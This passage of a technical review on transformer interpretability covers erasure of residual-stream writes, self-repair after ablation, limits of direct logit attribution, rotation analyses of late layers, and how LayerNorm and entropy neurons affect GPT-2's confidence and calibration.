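### Writes that a later component erases

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components free up space in the residual stream by removing what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear example in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer trained on web text and code. They measured how much of a write b remains in a later stream a with the projection ratio:

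PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means the write is fully present, and 0 means nothing remains along its direction. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention block in layer 2. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the early head's output.

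Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were reading the early head's output or just happened to respond to the same text. They subtracted that output from what the six heads copy and changed nothing else. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the six heads reading the early head's output.

DLA counts the early head's write even though little of it remains by the final layer. On prompts where the model correctly predicted "bottom", "State" or "Church", the head had a high DLA score for that token. But when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, its score stayed about the same, while the scores of other high-scoring heads changed a lot. They concluded that the head was not directly contributing to these predictions.

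This is the reverse of the puzzle about late MLPs, since the head has a high DLA score but little direct influence on the result. The head may still be useful, because its output stays in the stream until layer 2 and the components in between can use it. Janiak and colleagues compared DLA scores, not the model's predictions with and without the head.

A late MLP can change the prediction without showing up in DLA by erasing part of the stream. In the toy model, suppose the stream is (3, 1, 4) and an MLP writes (0, 0, −4). Its DLA score is zero for both tokens because neither logit uses the third coordinate. Deleting the MLP leaves the 4 in place, which makes the stream vector longer and lowers A's probability from 0.749 to 0.664. If other blocks follow, they also receive the unerased vector, which normally never reaches them. Cancedda's study found late components in LLaMA2 that remove a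 long vector of this kind, but only at the first token of the text.

### Later components that compensate for an ablation

When researchers delete a component, later ones often compensate for part of its missing effect. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with that layer's output on each of 15 other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

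In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLPs had been lowering the logit of the model's top token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Together, these changes offset about 70% of the resulting drop in the answer's logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, where the effect was strongest.

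The mix of compensating mechanisms changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs suppressing the top token less. The layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

A simple model can distinguish a later component that erases an earlier write from one that replaces it when it is missing. Suppose a component writes x, which is normally u and is zero when the component is ablated, and a later component adds f. If f is always −x, the sum is always zero. If f is zero when x is u, and u when x is zero, the sum is always u. Ablating the first component doesn't change the sum in either case, but that component normally contributes nothing to the sum when f erases its write, and all of it when f is only a replacement.

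The suppression in Chinchilla seems to conflict with the evidence from Oskin and others that late MLPs mostly promote the predicted token. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found a pattern in single neurons that may explain part of the difference. They ablated a head just before the last MLP block in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and selected the tokens for which that block compensated most. The block usually raised the correct token's logit, but the neuron that compensated most usually lowered that logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. A block can therefore promote a token overall while some of its neurons suppress it. This doesn't explain why entire MLP layers had a negative effect in Chinchilla.

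A few of these erasure neurons can provide much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The neuron responsible varied with the text. In the small Pythia model, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspected that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out.

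The overall amount of self-repair varied just as much, though averages over many tokens hide this. When the same head was deleted, later components compensated almost fully on some tokens and hardly at all on others. On some tokens they overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose.

The final normalisation accounted for part of the compensation. As a rough indication, Rushing and Nanda estimated that it restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting the figure for each token to between 0% and 100%. This is a share of the head's direct effect, not of the self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 logits and later changes restore 0.6, of which 0.3 comes from the normalisation, then the normalisation restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

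### When ablation shows less than DLA, and when it shows more

Self-repair makes a component look less important under ablation than under DLA, whereas late MLPs can look more important under ablation. Both happen because a component's total effect on a logit is its own DLA score plus whatever it causes later components to add. The table assumes a fixed normalisation scale.

| Component's own score | What it causes later components to add | Change in the logit when it is deleted | Possible cause |
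|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −0.7 | −0.3 | A later component erases most of the write, or a backup stays inactive because of it |
| +1.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | Later components overcompensate for the deletion |
| +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | A later MLP also uses the write to promote the token |
| 0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | A later component needs the write to promote the token |
| 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | The write activates a component that suppresses the token |

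Ablation shows a smaller effect than direct logit attribution when later components counteract the write's direct effect. This can happen when they suppress whichever token is leading, or when they would produce the same effect if the first component hadn't. Ablation shows a larger effect when later components change the logits in ways that depend on the write but aren't part of its direct effect.

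Which of these dominated in Chinchilla depended on depth. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as in the fourth row of the table. Self-repair was strongest in the middle layers. In the very late layers, only the direct effect was substantial. A large hidden effect is therefore less likely the closer an MLP is to the end, though a particular block could still have one, because these findings are averages over factual prompts.

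Studies of self-repair are also poorly suited to finding such blocks, because a component whose direct score is always near zero has no direct effect for other components to restore. Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads, not MLPs, and mostly analysed the 2% of tokens on which a head had its highest direct effect.

Self-repair could still hide part of an indirect effect. Suppose a late MLP with a DLA score of zero causes one head to raise the correct token's logit by 1.0. If a second head raises it by 0.6 whenever the first one doesn't, deleting the MLP lowers the logit by only 0.4. McGrath and colleagues left open whether models compensate for missing information as well as for missing direct effects. If they do, some late MLPs affect the prediction more than either DLA or ablation suggests.

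### Whether later components react to the deletion

It is odd that later components can replace a missing one, because a model never loses a component in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as a necessary cause because they had trained Chinchilla without it. They speculated that components sometimes fail during training, which would favor networks with backups.

Rushing and Nanda preferred the idea that the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, which each layer tends to correct. A later layer would then reduce any remaining error, including error caused by deleting a head. In support, they found heads that promote a token less when their own output is added to their input. But they noted that induction heads, which copy repeated text, don't seem to have backups.

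Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components already oppose the earlier one in normal operation, so deleting it removes what they were opposing and no component needs to detect the deletion. The researchers tested this on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried just over half of the effect on the verdict.

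Instead of deleting the core, they changed its activation in steps. The dose λ is 1 when the core has its normal activation and −1 when it has the activation from the opposite version of the statement. At 0 it is halfway between the two. A component that only switches on after a loss would stay flat and then rise. One that always responds to the core should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

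where "own" and γ are constants for each later component. A positive γ means that the component passes on the core's signal, and a negative γ means that it opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope for 68 of the 81 later neurons and other directions they tested, 52 negative and 16 positive. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Doses beyond −1 were no longer on the line.

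This is some of the best evidence that later MLPs read what earlier MLPs write in models of this size. In Qwen, for example, the core neurons are in layers 22 and 24 of 28, and a neuron in the last layer responds strongly to them. But the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about MLPs in general, because the researchers selected components whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth. Llama's single core neuron also directly promotes "true" and suppresses "false", so DLA would detect it. The study covers one task and one position in the prompt.

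Ablation can also exaggerate an indirect effect. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 4, so setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4. Besides removing the signal, this pushes the neuron four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement does, and later components respond to that larger shift. A large effect from zeroing an MLP with a low DLA score may therefore overstate what the MLP does on ordinary text.

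*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found that later components compensate, measuring this in Pythia, OPT and Llama models, but its results suggest that the response can involve several steps. One experiment tested heads that retrieve information from the text and later heads that act as their backups. Deleting the retrieval heads made the backups contribute more. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backups did not, and sometimes made them contribute slightly less. The backups must therefore be responding at least partly to changes in other components. In contrast, heads that suppress copied tokens suppressed less when they lost their direct input from the retrieval heads, so they seem to read the retrieval heads' output directly.

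Backups are also hard to find by deleting one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. These heads help the model choose the right name in a sentence when its three main name-copying heads are missing. Ranking heads by the effect of deleting each one placed a known backup above another head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

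## Is the answer turned onto the unembedding or written afresh?

A block can only add to the hidden vector that the skip connection carries forward, so it cannot directly turn that vector towards the answer, even though it is natural to picture translation into output coordinates as a rotation.

Suppose an MLP in the toy model writes (0, 0, 2) into an empty stream. Neither token's logit uses this vector. A later block then writes (2, 0, −2), so the sum is (2, 0, 0). The later block has erased the first write and added a new one that raises A's logit, but comparing the stream before and after that block would show a vector of length 2 turning through 90 degrees. DLA gives the first write a score of zero and attributes all of A's logit to the later block.

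Comparing the two streams doesn't show whether the later block used the hidden write. Deleting that write does.

| What the later block does | Stream before and after | Stream after, if the hidden write is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the third entry to the first | (0, 0, 2) → (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Always writes (2, 0, −2) | (0, 0, 2) → (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, −2) |
| Copies the third entry to the first | (0, 0, 2) → (2, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
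| Always writes (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) → (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0) |

A's logit depends on the hidden write only if the later block moves or copies the third entry. This can happen without the stream appearing to turn, because a copy leaves the original entry in place and the stream just grows. Most of the available evidence is about whether the stream turns or grows, but explaining why direct logit attribution misses the write requires knowing what the later block reads.

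### Erasing and strengthening in a large model

A negative cosine between a block's output and the stream it adds to is a rough indication of erasure. In the example, the write (2, 0, −2) has a cosine of −0.71 with the stream (0, 0, 2), while the copy (2, 0, 0) has a cosine of zero. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured this cosine in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. After the first few layers, blocks in the first half of the network mostly had negative cosines, so they tended to erase. Near the middle, the cosine changed sharply from negative to positive, and later blocks mostly strengthened what the stream already contained.

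This counts against late layers erasing the whole stream and rewriting it. It is weaker evidence about a single MLP's write, which is a small part of the stream. A later block could remove that write completely and still have a positive cosine if it strengthened the rest of the stream. Csordás and colleagues also note that if a block strengthens one feature and adds a new one, the new one doesn't show up in the cosine.

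They then skipped one layer at a time and let the rest of the model recompute. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the outputs of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but affected the prediction about as much. This suggests that late layers act on the prediction largely independently of each other, which limits how much translation can explain. But the experiment measured the size of the changes in later outputs, not their direction, and a small change along the answer's unembedding column can affect the prediction more than a large change in another direction.

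### Fitting the best rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis tests how well a rotation describes the change between two layers. Put the stream vectors at many token positions into the rows of a matrix X for the earlier layer and Y for the later one, and subtract the averages. Then find the orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that minimises

‖XR − Y‖²

The singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the solution, R = UVᵀ. The usual measure of fit is R², which is one minus the remaining error divided by ‖Y‖². It is 1 if a rotation explains the change perfectly.

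A rotation can fit well just because the vectors have barely changed, since leaving every vector alone counts as a rotation by zero degrees. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) cites earlier work that found Procrustes similarities above 0.99 between adjacent layers. The similarity dropped substantially when the researchers removed the part that the skip connection carries forward.

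### Oskin's small models

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, applied the method to the last few layers, where the answer appears. This study is separate from his work on neuron contributions described earlier. He trained nine models of GPT-2 Small's size (12 layers, 125 million parameters) on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text. The models differed only in their random seed. His results are averages over the five that were usable.

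Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fit rotation captured only 0.38 of the change. Oskin classed 64% of the later state as new content, meaning the part at right angles to the rotated earlier state. The stream's length also grew by a factor of 1.74, and a rotation cannot change length. As a control, he inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the method recovered it with an R² of 1.00.

A single rotation might fit badly because different tokens rotate differently, so Oskin fitted a separate rotation for each of 44 common token types. Even the types that moved furthest from the unembedding's directions, mostly function words and punctuation, reached an average R² of only 0.20. He concluded that the model adds its answer late instead of rotating stored content into it.

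He also applied the final normalisation and the unembedding to each write alone, and measured the angle between the resulting token scores and the model's final logits. For MLPs the angle stayed near 85 degrees through most of the network, then fell over the last four layers to about 55 degrees at the output. For attention writes it stayed between 75 and 96 degrees at every depth.

An angle near 90 degrees doesn't establish that the unembedding discards a write, although Oskin treats it as a sign of this. Suppose the final logits of three tokens are (2, −1, −1) and a write's scores are (0, 1, −1). The angle between these lists is 90 degrees, yet the write raises the second token by 2 logits relative to the third. W_U may discard a write at 90 degrees, or the write may clearly promote tokens unrelated to the final prediction, which DLA would detect.

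When Oskin used DLA to divide up the answer's logit, the last few MLPs supplied almost all of it, and the final one about a third. Attention and the token embedding contributed almost nothing. The parts of the writes that promoted other tokens largely cancelled out. This result is consistent with late MLPs writing token scores directly, but also with them converting information that earlier blocks wrote in hidden directions, because DLA would attribute the logit to the last MLPs in that case too, as it does to the later block in the toy example.

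One experiment suggests why a model might keep information away from the unembedding's directions. Attention averages vectors from several positions, so if those vectors already carried predictions, it would mix the predictions together. Oskin rotated the vectors that attention heads copy by 10 degrees towards the unembedding's directions, which raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of an average, the ratio fell to 1.05. MLPs don't mix positions, so this doesn't directly explain why they write in hidden directions. Oskin suggests they do so because the information they work with is already there.

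### What a poor rotation fit rules out

The value of 0.38 is good evidence that rotation alone does not produce the answer in these models. It does not rule out translation, because a later block can translate a hidden write without rotating the residual stream.

Suppose the first and third entries of the toy stream vary independently and by the same amount from text to text, and a later block always adds k times the third entry to the first. This is pure translation, but the best rotation has an R² of only 0.82 for k = 1, 0.61 for k = 2 and 0.39 for k = 4, so the fit gets worse as the translation gets stronger. With k = 2 the stream grows by a factor of 1.73, close to Oskin's figure, so this simple copy alone can't explain his lower R². A fixed matrix that strongly stretched a few of the 768 directions could still produce both his growth factor and his R².

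Another of Oskin's experiments shows that R² can't measure how much turning takes place. He trained more models with a fixed 90-degree rotation built in halfway through the network. The best-fit rotation, R, again captured about 0.38 of the change across that point, which he takes as a sign that these models also add their answers. But the built-in rotation is itself a turn, and it doesn't affect R² because R can absorb any fixed rotation, leaving the same error with or without it.

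### Concept directions that turn but stay hidden

The same models do contain a nearly rigid rotation. Oskin tracked how a set of directions that represent concepts changed from one layer to the next. He fitted a rotation to about 250,000 ordinary stream vectors, without using the concept directions, and then applied it to those directions. The rotation predicted their positions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they stayed still. The concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer but stayed roughly at right angles to the unembedding's directions.

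A layer can produce this kind of turn by addition, without erasing anything. If it adds to each vector a second vector at right angles to it and 0.55 times as long, the sum points 29 degrees away from the original and is 14% longer. If the layer's average response is the matrix A, the stream h becomes (I + A)h, and the turn comes from the asymmetry of A. Oskin found that A was about as asymmetric as a random matrix.

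These two results are compatible because the rotation changes which hidden directions represent a concept, while separate writes add the answer in directions that W_U reads. A late MLP that writes along a concept direction would therefore not gain a DLA score just because later layers rotate that direction. Some later block would also have to read the concept and promote a token.

Late layers in larger models may turn such directions less. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) examined the Jacobians of Llama, OLMo and Gemma models, the first two with 7 to 8 billion parameters. According to Oskin's summary, rotation dominated the early layers, while the late layers' Jacobians were closer to symmetric. A symmetric matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along fixed perpendicular directions. This agrees with the finding that late layers in the 70-billion-parameter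 Llama mostly strengthen what is already there.

### Rotation, scaling and a full matrix as translators

Researchers can also try to build the translator themselves. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) studied early exit, which saves computation by producing a token from an intermediate layer. Kaplan took the stream at layer 12 of a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, applied several kinds of fitted map, and passed the result through the model's final normalisation and unembedding. He counted a prediction as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the full model's probability.

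| Map from layer 12 to the output coordinates | Share of acceptable predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003 to 0.014 |
| Rotation | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Rotation and one overall scale factor | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| Full matrix | 0.61 to 0.78 |

The scale factor of 10.4 presumably produces such a big gain by making the stream large relative to the constant vector that Kaplan's readout adds. Scaling alone would have no effect, because the final normalisation removes it. The gain may therefore be weak evidence of how the later layers transform the stream.

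The further gain from the full matrix is more informative because the matrix can suppress some directions and keep others, which neither a rotation nor a single scale factor can do. The matrix's median singular value was 1.01, so it barely changed the length of a typical direction. But its largest singular value was 118 times its smallest, and it shrank a minority of directions by a factor of up to 50.

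Erasing and rewriting can require this kind of suppression. Suppose the later block adds the third entry of the toy stream to the first and clears the third. Then (1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 1) both become (3, 0, 0). A rotation can't describe this step, because it never maps two different streams to the same one. A fitted matrix can also suppress a direction because that direction doesn't help predict the output, so Kaplan's result doesn't show that the model itself erases those directions.

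Adding a small neural network to the matrix raised the share of acceptable predictions on new text only from 0.638 to 0.645, so at this depth a nonlinear readout recovered little more of the final prediction than a linear one. But a matrix's performance depended on the text used to fit it. A matrix fitted to prose scored 0.663 on prose and 0.165 on code. One fitted to prose, code and information extraction together did nearly as well on each as a matrix fitted to that one alone.

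That last result somewhat supports the idea of a single matrix for most texts. But like the tuned lens, Kaplan's matrix can reflect mere correlations. His comparison also starts halfway through a small model, with 12 layers remaining, so it doesn't show how much translation happens after a late MLP.

### Counts that the model stores but fails to output

Information in hidden directions does not always reach the output. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave models passages that mentioned animals and asked how many of one kind there were. Linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the stream's entries, recovered the count with an R² above 0.99 in Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. Yet Qwen3-8B chose the right digit only 13.7% of the time when restricted to the nine digits, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

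The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the unembedding columns of the number tokens, with an average absolute cosine of at most 0.032 at any layer, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. High dimension alone does not force the cosine to be this low, since a probe for the token the model was about to predict had a cosine of 0.115.

Garcia then retrained only the nine unembedding columns for the digits. Accuracy among the digits rose to 60.7%, so the final stream still contained usable information about the count, but accuracy in free generation was 0%. Small trainable additions to the attention weights worked better, raising free-generation accuracy to 83.1%. These additions hardly changed how well the early count direction lined up with the digits' columns, but the unembedding could now read the count from the last layer. Later components can therefore learn to convert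 a hidden count into a digit, even though they had mostly failed to do so on these prompts.

This is evidence against a general translation that converts everything in the stream into output coordinates, because such a translation would have converted the count too. Later layers seem instead to convert particular kinds of information in particular contexts.

However, a low cosine between the count direction and W_U does not by itself explain the failure. On more natural counting prompts in a chat format, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 88.7% of the time, although the average cosine was only 0.015. The model could write up to 15 tokens, so it may have reached the answer in several steps. It may also rely on a different representation of the count from the one the probe found.

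### What would decide the matter in a large model

Oskin's evidence for late addition is detailed, but it comes from one researcher and one small design. Almost half of his training runs failed, which he attributes partly to leaving out common stabilising techniques. Kaplan and Garcia also worked alone. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) independently supports one of Oskin's side results, that models trained from different seeds store concepts in unrelated directions. It found that the residual streams of nine separately trained 70-million-parameter Pythia models differed by what looked like random rotations. This finding doesn't test whether a model adds its answer or translates it.

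Oskin's models also use tied embeddings, so the same matrix turns tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end. The stream therefore begins along the current token's unembedding column. The current token is usually the wrong prediction, so the model has to outweigh or remove that component. The angles Oskin measured may partly reflect this constraint, which Garcia's main models don't face because they have separate matrices.

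A better test would use a large model with untied embeddings and a late MLP that has a near-zero DLA score but a substantial total effect. The test would subtract the MLP's output from the input to each later block, one block at a time, and leave everything else unchanged. If a block's output stays the same, the block made its contribution without using the MLP's output. If the block's output changes, unembedding the change shows whether the block had used the MLP's output to promote the answer, and the change's component along the MLP's output shows whether the block had also erased that output.

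Repeating this on many texts would distinguish translation from a response to context. One could fit a single matrix that predicts each later block's change from the MLP's write, then test it on new texts. Accurate predictions would point to translation, while poor ones would point to a response to context if the changes are also large and promote the answer. Csordás and colleagues have already done this subtraction for whole layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but they reported only how much each later layer's output changed. They did not report the direction of those changes or run the same test on single MLP writes.

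## How much does a model depend on the normalisation route?

A model may contain neurons that act through the final normalisation but not need them. Ablating these neurons shows only what they do in the trained model. To test whether the model needs this route, researchers have to remove it, let the other weights adapt, and measure what gets worse. Baroni and colleagues did this for the four GPT-2 models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

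### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation. Baroni and colleagues replaced it with a constant, its average over the tokens in a training batch, and kept the mean subtraction, the gains and the bias. With this change, a write to the residual stream can no longer alter the logits by making the stream vector longer or shorter.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models beyond repair, so the researchers replaced them one at a time while training the model further on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They replaced the LayerNorms that feed the MLPs first, then those that feed the attention heads, and the final LayerNorm last. This took 500 training steps for GPT-2 Medium, or about 260 million tokens. To keep training stable, they also penalised differences in the stream's standard deviation between positions.

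Extra training changes a model even if LayerNorm stays in place, so Baroni and colleagues trained control copies for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact and without the penalty. The table shows the loss on held-out OpenWebText pages. The last two columns show the loss of the model without LayerNorm minus the control's loss, first on OpenWebText and then on the Pile, a more varied collection of text. The researchers had removed Pile passages containing tokens that don't appear in OpenWebText.

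| Model | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Cost, OpenWebText | Cost, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

A loss gap of 0.067 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 6.5% less probability than the control does, and a gap of 0.025 means about 2.5% less. Longer training didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm gives these models a small, lasting advantage. The gap reflects the removal of every normalisation in the model (25 in GPT-2 Small), so removing only the final one would probably raise the loss less.

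The filtered results leave out one failure. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The increase came from three passages out of 10,000, which contained tokens or combinations of tokens that were absent from the extra training, such as a tab after a line break. The loss on some of these tokens was in the millions, which requires logits millions apart. LayerNorm would have prevented this because it gives the stream a fixed length before the gains, which limits the size of every logit. LayerNorm's division may therefore matter more on unusual text than the average loss on filtered text suggests.

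### What happened to the accuracy of DLA

Baroni and colleagues also checked DLA scores against actual removals. They subtracted each attention head's output from GPT-2 Small's final stream, recomputed the correct token's logit, and compared the change with the head's score. They call this change the direct effect, but unlike McGrath and colleagues they let the final LayerNorm adjust its scale. The gap between the two numbers is therefore the scale term from the four-term accounting. They expressed it as

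error = average |DLA score − change in logit| / average |change in logit|

Over 1,000 passages, the error was 49% in the original model, 58% in the control and 0% in the model without LayerNorm. The last figure is necessarily zero because, without the division, both calculations apply the same linear map.

An error of 49% suggests that the scale matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence about predictions, because a change of scale can move all logits together without affecting the probabilities. Suppose every logit is near −60 and removing a head shortens the stream by 0.5%. All the logits then fall by about 0.3. An error measured on one logit includes that shift unless the researcher centres the logits first. Also, the test covered attention heads, and an MLP block may change the stream's length by a different amount.

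Removing LayerNorm corrects only the scale term. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing part of the stream with its value from a different prompt. Researchers had partly blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but on 480 prompts in GPT-2 Small, the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm. This suggests that other nonlinear parts of the model are a larger source of error for methods that estimate total effects.

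### Neurons that keep their weights but lose their effect

The clearest evidence about entropy neurons comes from the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. Baroni and colleagues ranked its neurons by the length of their output vectors divided by LogitVar, which favours long vectors that affect all tokens almost equally. The same three neurons were the top three in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Both retrained models still had an effective null space of W_U, though it was slightly smaller, and the top neuron still wrote mostly into it.

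Replacing each neuron's activation with its average raised the loss in the original model. The effect was weaker in the control and disappeared in the model without LayerNorm. Ablating all three neurons together lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3% and changed its loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither entropy nor loss changed.

A last-layer neuron can affect the logits only directly or by changing the normalisation scale. In this comparison, the neurons' output vectors and the unembedding stay nearly the same, so the neurons can still affect the logits directly. If their effect had come from small direct contributions, ablating them would still have changed the loss. It didn't, so their effect in the original model must have come from the scale.

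The surviving weights don't show that the neurons are still useful, because with the study's settings, ordinary weight decay would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.3% in 500 steps.

The comparison has two limitations. Extra training alone had already weakened the neurons, so the removal did not cause the whole drop from the original model. Also, replacing an activation with its average has no effect if training has made that activation constant, so it would also help to know whether the activations still varied. Stolfo and colleagues' frozen-scale ablations avoid both problems by comparing two runs with the same weights, and they lead to the same conclusion.

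GPT-2 XL is a partial exception. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating its top three neurons changed the model's confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. This is compatible with the mechanism, since a neuron can raise or lower the scale, but it means that the highest-ranked neurons in a new model may not lower confidence.

### Why the loss barely responds to a change in confidence

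Average loss is a poor measure of a change in confidence, so the three neurons may matter even though they change the loss by only 0.1%. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.8, gives the rest to one other token, and is right 80% of the time. If S rises by 10%, the top token's probability falls to 0.779. The entropy rises by 5.5%, but the average loss rises by only 0.26%. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy already has the scale that minimises its loss, so small changes in either direction raise the loss only slightly.

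Expected calibration error is more sensitive. It is the average gap between the probability a model gives its predictions and how often they are right. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium, this error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (They print the first figure as 0.0019, but give a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, so the model had become overconfident. In GPT-2 XL, calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025, and the model without LayerNorm was slightly less confident than the control.

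Removing the entropy neurons' effect probably explains only part of these changes. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three lowered the entropy by about a quarter as much as removing LayerNorm did. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06, so most of the increase in loss must have another cause. Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention heads and MLPs work less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

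With a little more training, GPT-2's other weights can do nearly all of what the normalisation scale did to reduce average loss, and somewhat less of what it did to improve calibration. This limits how important the normalisation route can be to language modelling in general, but the original model may still depend on it heavily, because its other weights haven't been trained to compensate.

### Similar neurons in larger models

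Researchers can look for entropy neurons in a new model using only its weights. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compared versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In each version, the researchers selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors. For each model, between eight and ten of the selected neurons were the same before and after post-training. Two random selections of ten from the 3,584 eligible neurons in Llama 3.1 would usually have none in common.

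The researchers didn't ablate any neurons for this comparison, so it shows only that the neurons persist. It doesn't justify their conclusion that entropy neurons can't explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from base models. If post-training makes a neuron more or less active, its effect changes even when its output vector stays the same, and comparing output vectors can't detect this.

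Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (*INTRYGUE*, 2026) ablated such neurons in three open models, with between 4 and 13 billion parameters, that answered questions using documents supplied in the prompt. They selected the 30 last-layer neurons with the lowest LogitVar and replaced their activations with averages. The entropy of the answers fell consistently in all three models, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer hardly changed it.

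Kuleshova and colleagues also ablated the five strongest induction heads. In all three models this typically made the entropy neurons less active, while ablating five random heads made almost no difference. Stolfo and colleagues had found the same link in GPT-2 Small, but only on repeated text. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this link makes entropy a poor warning sign of false answers, because copying correctly from a document also activates neurons that lower the model's confidence.

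These ablations show that the neurons affect confidence in models much larger than GPT-2, but not whether the effect is direct or comes through the normalisation scale.

### Tests of the scale beyond GPT-2

Freezing the normalisation scale, as Stolfo and colleagues did, can separate the two routes. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, without first selecting individual neurons.

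Sun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at the last layer. Each unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, detects one direction in the stream and adds another when rebuilding it. Most latents are active on few tokens. Some, which they call dense, are active on more than 10%, and it was unclear whether these were real features of the model or flaws in the autoencoder.

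Sun and colleagues calculated how much of each latent's detecting direction lay in the ten directions that the unembedding reads most weakly. The share exceeded 0.2 for only 0.4% of latents. Three quarters of those latents were dense, which amounts to 40% of all dense latents. Many dense latents therefore represent parts of the stream that barely affect the logits directly.

To see what the null-space latents do, Sun and colleagues fixed the residual stream's component along a latent's decoder direction at a constant value and measured the change in the output's entropy, then compared the results with those for 50 random latents. Some of the null-space latents had much larger effects than the random ones, and latent 14325 stood out. When they froze the RMSNorm scale and repeated the test, the entropy changed substantially less.

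This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B adjusts its confidence through the scale. It doesn't show which blocks are responsible, because the intervention edits the whole stream, which combines every block's output. Some null-space latents had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues suggest that these may be related to attention sinks.

### Changes of answer that the scale cannot explain

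*Context Copying Modulation* tested whether entropy neurons affect the choice between a statement in the prompt and a fact the model has learned. One prompt was "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could repeat "Italy", give the learned answer "France", or say something else. The researchers replaced the entropy neurons' activations with their averages in five models and always took the most likely token. For comparison, they ablated 100 random sets of last-layer neurons, each the same size as the set of entropy neurons.

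The table shows how often the ablation changed the source of the answer (prompt, learned fact or neither), compared with the random sets. The last two columns give the share of answers that switched to the prompt's answer, among those that matched neither source before the ablation.

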